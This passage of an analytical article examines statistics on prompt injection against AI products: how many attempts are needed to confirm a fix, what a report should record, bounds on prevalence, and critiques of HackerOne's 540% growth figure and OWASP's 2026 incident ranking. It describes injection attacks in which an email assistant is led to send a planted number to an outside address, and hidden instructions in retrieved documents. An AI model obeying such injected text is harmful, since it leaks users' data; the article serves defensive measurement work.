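Random failures make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. An attack with a 30% success rate fails 10 times in a row 2.8% of the time even if the vendor has changed nothing. At a 10% success rate, that happens 35% of the time.

After $n$ failures and no successes, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is

$$s_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

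The approximation is good when $n$ is about 30 or more.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Successes against 1,000 targets at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The same calculation helps interpret reports of a 0% attack success rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but if each scenario counts as one independent attempt, a true success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios would still be plausible.

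Many fixes only make an attack less likely to work. tianpan.co suggests that a vendor's public notice should state the new success rate and warn that the same class of attack may return in a later model. Measuring the new rate takes more work than most triagers are used to. If a fix lowers an attack's success rate from 30% to 10%, 10 attempts before the fix would typically produce three successes and 10 attempts after it would produce one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting the difference, the vendor would need about 62 attempts on each version.

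A vendor testing a fix would also have to try new wordings of the attack. The gap between fixed and adapted attacks in *BrowseSafe++* suggests that replaying only the researcher's original prompt could make a fix look much more effective than it is.

Wrongly confirming that a flaw is fixed can also inflate the statistics. If a company marks a flaw as resolved because 10 attempts to reproduce it happened to fail, and another researcher reports it a month later, the triage team may accept the report as new and count the same flaw twice.

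### What a report should record

A researcher can prevent many of these problems by recording a few details. According to tianpan.co, a report should include the prompt, the model version and configuration, the success rate over a stated number of attempts (typically at least 20) and a transcript of at least one success. Microsoft also asks for the conversation ID. The table shows an invented record for an email assistant.

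| Detail | Example | What it helps triage do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | Version 4.2, November 12, 2026, 14:00 to 16:00 UTC | Check whether an update came before triage |
| Settings | Default temperature, memory off, email tool on, no confirmation required | Set up a matching account |
| Starting point | New conversation for each attempt, same three emails in the inbox | Rule out effects of earlier messages |
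| Attempts and successes | 50 attempts, 12 successes | Estimate the rate and its uncertainty |
| Definition of success | The planted 12-digit number arrived at an outside address | Exclude invented results |

If the product doesn't show its model version, the exact time is the best substitute, since the vendor can look up which version was running. Hydari and Iqbal also recommend saving the retrieved documents and tool outputs so that someone can replay the attack under the same conditions.

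The number of attempts matters as much as the percentage. With 12 successes in 50 attempts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 14% to 37%, so the attack almost certainly falls short of a 50% threshold. With 10 successes in 20, the interval runs from 30% to 70%, and the triage team would need more attempts to decide whether the attack meets the threshold.

These records would also be useful long after triage. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reconstructed its counts from published percentages because nobody had kept a log of individual attempts, so its intervals can't be recalculated from the original data. If a platform kept the number of attempts and successes for every AI report, including rejected ones, it could apply the same threshold to two years of reports and remove the effect of a rule change from its growth figure.

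## Testing a claim about prevalence against the figures

Writers can cite the same 540% increase for a modest claim ("researchers reported more prompt injection") or a sweeping one ("most AI products are open to prompt injection"). A reader can test such a claim by restating it to name the flaw, the products and the period, then finding it in the table below, which starts with the claims that need the least evidence. If the publisher hasn't released the evidence the claim needs, the reader can use a weaker claim that the released evidence supports.

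| Claim | Evidence it needs | Has HackerOne published this for prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists in deployed products | One valid report about a live product | Yes, in effect |
| Researchers found at least this many | A count of distinct valid reports | No |
| Reports rose | Two counts, or a growth figure, under one definition | Yes, if relabeling was minor |
| Reports per program rose | The number of programs open to testing, and for how long | Partly |
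| The flaw is becoming more common | Comparable products, testing effort and triage rules in both periods | No |
| This share of products has the flaw | A defined set of products, and a representative test or defensible assumptions | No |

A publisher can show that reports of a vulnerability rose without showing how many there were. HackerOne, for example, released a growth rate for prompt injection reports but no count.

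"Becoming more common" can mean that more products have a flaw or that a larger share of products have it. If the number of AI products triples and 40% of them have the flaw throughout, the number of vulnerable products triples but prevalence stays at 40%. A criminal looking for targets benefits from the larger number, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular chatbot should care about the share.

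### Putting bounds on prevalence

Suppose there are 1,000 AI products. Of these, 300 accept reports of prompt injection, and 90 of the 300 have received at least one valid report in the past year. Prevalence is then at least 90 / 1,000 = 9%. It could be as high as 100%, because the other 210 products may have flaws that nobody reported, and so may all 700 that don't accept reports.

Even the 9% holds only if triage was right about all 90 products and none of the companies has fully fixed the flaw. If 60 have fixed it, only 30 products are known to have the flaw today, and the lower bound is 3%. The 9% would then be a lower bound on the share of products that had the flaw at some point in the year.

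Now suppose testing finds 60% of the affected products among the 300. The 90 products with reports then imply 90 / 0.60 = 150 affected products, or half of the 300. Overall prevalence could be anywhere from 150 / 1,000 = 15%, if none of the other 700 products has the flaw, to 850 / 1,000 = 85%, if all of them do.

In general, let $a$ be the share of products that accept reports, $r$ the share of those with a valid report, and $d$ the share of affected products that testing finds. Then

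$$\frac{ar}{d} \;\le\; \text{prevalence} \;\le\; \frac{ar}{d} + (1 - a)$$

The table shows what each assumption contributes.

| Assumption | Lowest possible prevalence | Highest possible prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Triage was right and the flaws are still there | 9% | 100% |
| Testing also finds 60% of affected products | 15% | 85% |
| In addition, the 700 are at least as vulnerable as the 300 | 50% | 85% |
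| Instead, the 700 are at most as vulnerable as the 300 | 15% | 50% |

The 60% assumption narrows the range from both ends. It adds 60 affected products that nobody has reported, which raises the lower bound, and it implies that 150 of the 300 are free of the flaw, which lowers the upper bound. The remaining gap of 70 percentage points is the share of products that don't accept reports, so more testing of the 300 can't reduce it.

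Narrowing the range further requires information or assumptions about the 700. Companies without a reporting program may spend less on security, which would make their products more vulnerable. But many of their products may be simple chatbots that never read outside content and can't take actions, which would leave little opportunity for indirect injection.

The 60% is also uncertain. It can't be below 30%, because the 90 products would then imply more than 300 affected ones. If it could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, the bounds widen to 10% and 92.5%. A company could estimate this percentage by planting known flaws in a copy of its product and counting how many of them researchers find. Chao1, the formula that uses duplicates to estimate unreported flaws, gives only a minimum for the number of flaws in one product and doesn't estimate the share of products affected.

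Testing a random sample of the 700 would help much more than collecting more bounty reports. Suppose testers examine 50 of them thoroughly and find the flaw in 20, or 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. Combined with the 150 affected products among the 300, this gives an overall prevalence estimate of 43%, with a range of 34% to 53%. That range is 19 points wide, down from 70 without the sample.

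The same bounds rarely prove that prevalence rose. Proving a rise without assumptions about untested products requires the lowest possible value in the second year to exceed the highest possible value in the first. If 30% of products accepted reports in the first year, the highest possible value was at least 70%. If 60% accepted them in the second, the lowest possible value was at most 60%. Even if every product that accepted reports in the second year had received a valid one, that wouldn't prove an increase across the market.

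### The "fastest-growing threat"

In its October 2025 press release, HackerOne called prompt injection "the fastest-growing threat in AI security". Its data support the narrower claim that, among the ten types of AI flaw HackerOne tracked, valid reports of prompt injection grew by the largest percentage from the year ending in June 2024 to the next.

A skeptic might object that percentages are easily large when the base is tiny, since a category that goes from 5 reports to 32 also grows by 540%. This probably isn't what happened. Growth in all AI reports is an average of growth in the categories, weighted by their size in the base year. Suppose that each report belongs to one category and that no other category grew faster than the 152% for disclosure of sensitive information. If $p$ is the base-year share of AI reports that concerned prompt injection, then

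$$5.40p + 1.52(1 - p) \ge 2.10$$

so $p$ is at least 0.15. Prompt injection would have made up at least 15% of AI reports in the base year and supplied at least 38% of the increase. If another category grew faster than 152%, these minimums would be lower.

The word "threat" is more misleading because it suggests that attackers are using the flaw more. HackerOne counted reports from researchers, not attacks by criminals. But in a webinar summary, HackerOne wrote that "prompt injection attacks surged 540%", and SecurityBrief also reported that attacks had risen by that amount. Counting attacks would require logs or incident records, and the number of attacks could have risen or fallen in the same year.

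The data also don't show that a growing share of products has the flaw. Reports per program rose, and companies may have made more products vulnerable by connecting models to email and other tools. But the increase could also come from more testing, better techniques or relabeling, and the published figures can't be used to separate these causes.

HackerOne's 2026 page gives a two-year rise of 557% for system prompt leakage but no comparable figure for prompt injection, so it isn't clear that prompt injection is still growing fastest.

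HackerOne also has a commercial reason to emphasize the 540%. On March 18, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched its Agentic Prompt Injection Testing product with the headline claim that AI vulnerabilities had surged 540%. That figure applied only to prompt injection, while valid AI reports overall had risen 210%. The text below the headline correctly attributed the increase to validated prompt injection vulnerabilities reported on the platform, but it presented the rise as current when the data had ended almost nine months earlier.

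The figure may be correct despite the conflict of interest, but the choice of figure is less informative because a company selling tests for prompt injection would be unlikely to put a smaller percentage in the headline.

The new product could also affect later statistics. It sends sequences of attacks to live applications, some of them through documents the model retrieves, and checks whether the applications expose data or misuse tools. If HackerOne adds the results to its count of valid reports, strong sales would raise the count even if customers' products did not become more vulnerable.

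However, this kind of testing could produce much better evidence than bounties do, because HackerOne would know how many applications it tested and what it tried on each. If it ran the same attacks on 200 customers' applications and 120 leaked data, the attacks would have succeeded on 60% of them, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. This would measure prevalence among applications whose owners bought a test, which may differ from the rest of the market.

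### Are AI flaws overtaking conventional ones?

TechRadar reported HackerOne's 2024 figures as showing that AI safety issues made up 55% of all reported vulnerabilities, which implied that AI flaws had already overtaken conventional ones. A reader who compares the 210% growth in valid AI reports with the 7% growth in valid reports overall could get the impression that AI flaws will soon overtake conventional ones.

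Growth rates alone can't establish how common AI vulnerability reports are. They were probably only 3% or 4% of HackerOne's valid reports in the 2025 edition, so reports of conventional flaws still far outnumbered them.

A forecast of when AI reports will outnumber the rest is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. Suppose AI reports made up 3.8% of the total in the year to June 2025, or one for every 25 others. If they kept growing by 210% a year while other reports grew by about 4%, they would become the majority in about three years. But the 210% is HackerOne's headline figure for a single year. At the average pace in the 2026 edition, where AI reports grew 222% over two years, it would take about six years. This comparison mixes two editions with different definitions, so it only illustrates the sensitivity. Both calculations assume constant growth but give no reason to expect it.

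Anyone claiming that AI vulnerabilities will overtake other kinds also has to specify whether they mean only flaws specific to models or any flaw in a product that contains a model. If most software eventually has an AI feature, "AI vulnerabilities" could become the majority under the second definition even if developers make the same mistakes as before.

### The platforms' case for their data

A reproducible bounty report is among the strongest evidence that a flaw exists in deployed products. Researchers test live products with their real permissions and connections to other software, whereas benchmarks usually test models in simulated tasks. Triage teams then check the findings, which makes them better evidence of a working attack than a survey of what security staff fear.

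HackerOne goes further and says its 2025 edition shows "where attackers are focusing now". It says the edition is built on more than 580,000 validated vulnerabilities. That total must cover many years, since there were 84,900 valid reports in the latest year. If about 3,200 of those reports concerned AI, they make up less than 1% of the 580,000, so the large total adds little support to conclusions about AI.

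Researchers use many of the same techniques as criminals, and some of their findings presumably anticipate real attacks. But the two groups have different incentives. A criminal can keep using one simple method for as long as it makes money, while a researcher usually earns nothing for reporting the same flaw twice. Criminals also don't care whether a flaw is within a bounty program's scope. Bounty data should therefore be a better guide to what attackers could do than to what they are doing.

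### A comparison with OWASP's incidents

OWASP's 2026 list of risks to language model applications offers a partial test of HackerOne's claim about attackers. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) said that the list drew on thousands of real-world AI security incidents. According to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, then used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners for three quarters, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the vote.

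Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. If HackerOne's reports closely reflected attackers' methods, we would expect prompt injection to rank high among incidents too. Its low rank is therefore some evidence against HackerOne's claim, though the incident data have several problems of their own.

A vulnerability database mostly records flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them, so part of OWASP's incident data is closer to HackerOne's reports than to a record of attacks. Such databases also miss many flaws in services that run on a vendor's own servers, because some vendors, including OpenAI, generally don't assign public identifiers to those flaws. Many chatbots run this way, so the databases could miss a lot of prompt injection.

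Incident counts also depend on classification. A victim who notices leaked data may never find the hidden text that caused the leak, so the incident is more likely to count as disclosure of sensitive information than as prompt injection. Misinformation, which ranked near the top by number of incidents, doesn't require an attacker, because a model can give a wrong answer by accident.

The 1,075 incidents that OWASP couldn't sort could also change the ranking. If each sorted incident belongs to one category and prompt injection came 11th or lower, at least ten other categories had at least as many incidents, so prompt injection could account for at most 6,639 / 11, or about 600. If every unsorted incident also involved prompt injection, its total would be almost 1,700, or 22% of all incidents. This is an extreme case, but a much smaller share of the unsorted incidents might be enough to put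 prompt injection in the top ten.

OWASP attributes the low count to how hard security teams fight prompt injection. The security vendor Invicti goes further in its account of the list, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and treats the low count as a sign that defenses work. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti and Wilson can both be right if protections outside the model, such as limits on what it can access, stop most of the damage.

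Researchers could test this explanation by comparing similar products with strong and weak protections. If defenses explain the low count, the products with weak protections should have more incidents. If both groups have equally few, attackers are probably using easier methods or the databases are missing the attacks.

Prompt injection's first place on the final list doesn't support HackerOne's claim, because that ranking comes mainly from the vote. According to Invicti, the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which came second. If that means it was second in both, a weighted average of its ranks would be 2. Prompt injection was first in the vote and 11th at best by incidents, so its average would be at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), and it would not have come first. OWASP presumably either combined scores rather than ranks, with prompt injection far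 ahead in the vote, or adjusted for the effect of defenses.

The voters may also have read the platforms' statistics, and some have products to sell. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company.

HackerOne's data agree better with the incidents on misinformation. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top by incidents, and HackerOne reported a 455% rise in reports of it over two years. This modestly supports the idea that bounty reports can reveal problems that experts underrate, although a rise in reports is not the same measurement as a high rank.

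Reports of improper output handling on HackerOne rose 264% in two years, while OWASP moved it from fifth place to tenth. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that it fell because other risks had become more urgent, not because it had become safer. Neither the rise in reports nor the lower rank shows what happened to its prevalence.

Incident data may improve. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn national authorities of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. These warnings would give a much closer count of attacks than a vulnerability database does. But Constantin notes that the law covers products rather than how customers deploy an AI agent. If a customer gives an agent access to far more files than it needs and an attacker exploits that access, the manufacturer might have nothing to report.

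### Disclosures that would permit stronger claims

Platforms could support much stronger claims without naming customers or publishing individual reports. These disclosures would make the biggest difference:

| Disclosure | What it would allow readers to establish |
|---|---|
| Absolute counts of distinct valid reports, under one definition | How many flaws researchers found at minimum, and whether the growth came from a tiny base |
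| Results for a fixed panel of programs | Whether reports rose where the same companies were open to testing throughout |
| Submissions by reason for rejection | Whether growth came from more submissions or a higher acceptance rate |
| Dates of scope changes | How much of a jump followed new rules |
| Testing effort, such as hours or number of researchers | Whether the same amount of searching turned up more flaws |

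Using one definition for all counts will matter even more if HackerOne adopts OWASP's 2026 categories. According to Invicti, prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video, as well as instructions that persist in a model's memory. "System prompt leakage" has become "hidden context exposure", which also covers information such as descriptions of the tools a model can use. A platform that switches to the new categories should publish at least one year's counts under both lists, so that readers can distinguish growth from the change in definitions.

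An invented example shows how much a fixed panel and effort data could change the interpretation of a 540% rise:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid injection reports, all programs | 450 | 2,880 | +540% |
| Valid injection reports, 280 programs open throughout both years | 400 | 600 | +50% |
| Hours of testing in those 280 programs | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |
| Reports per 1,000 hours in those programs | 40 | 40 | None |

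Most of the increase comes from programs outside the panel, and in the 280 stable programs, reports grew only as fast as testing. This doesn't prove that prevalence stayed the same. Researchers tend to find the easy flaws first, and companies fix some of them, so one would normally expect fewer reports per hour in the second year. A steady rate could mean that developers had added new flaws or that researchers had better tools.

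Testing effort is the hardest item to collect, because researchers test products outside the platform's systems and it can't see most of the hours they spend. The platform could ask for those hours on its submission form, but people who searched and found nothing wouldn't fill one in. The number of researchers who submitted any report, including rejected ones, would be easier to publish but a cruder measure. Effort is easier to measure in automated tests, because the operator can log every attempt.

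A fixed panel also covers only companies that chose to accept reports. To estimate prevalence across the market, researchers would still need to draw a random sample from a list of AI products, get permission to test them, and apply the same attacks and success criteria to each.
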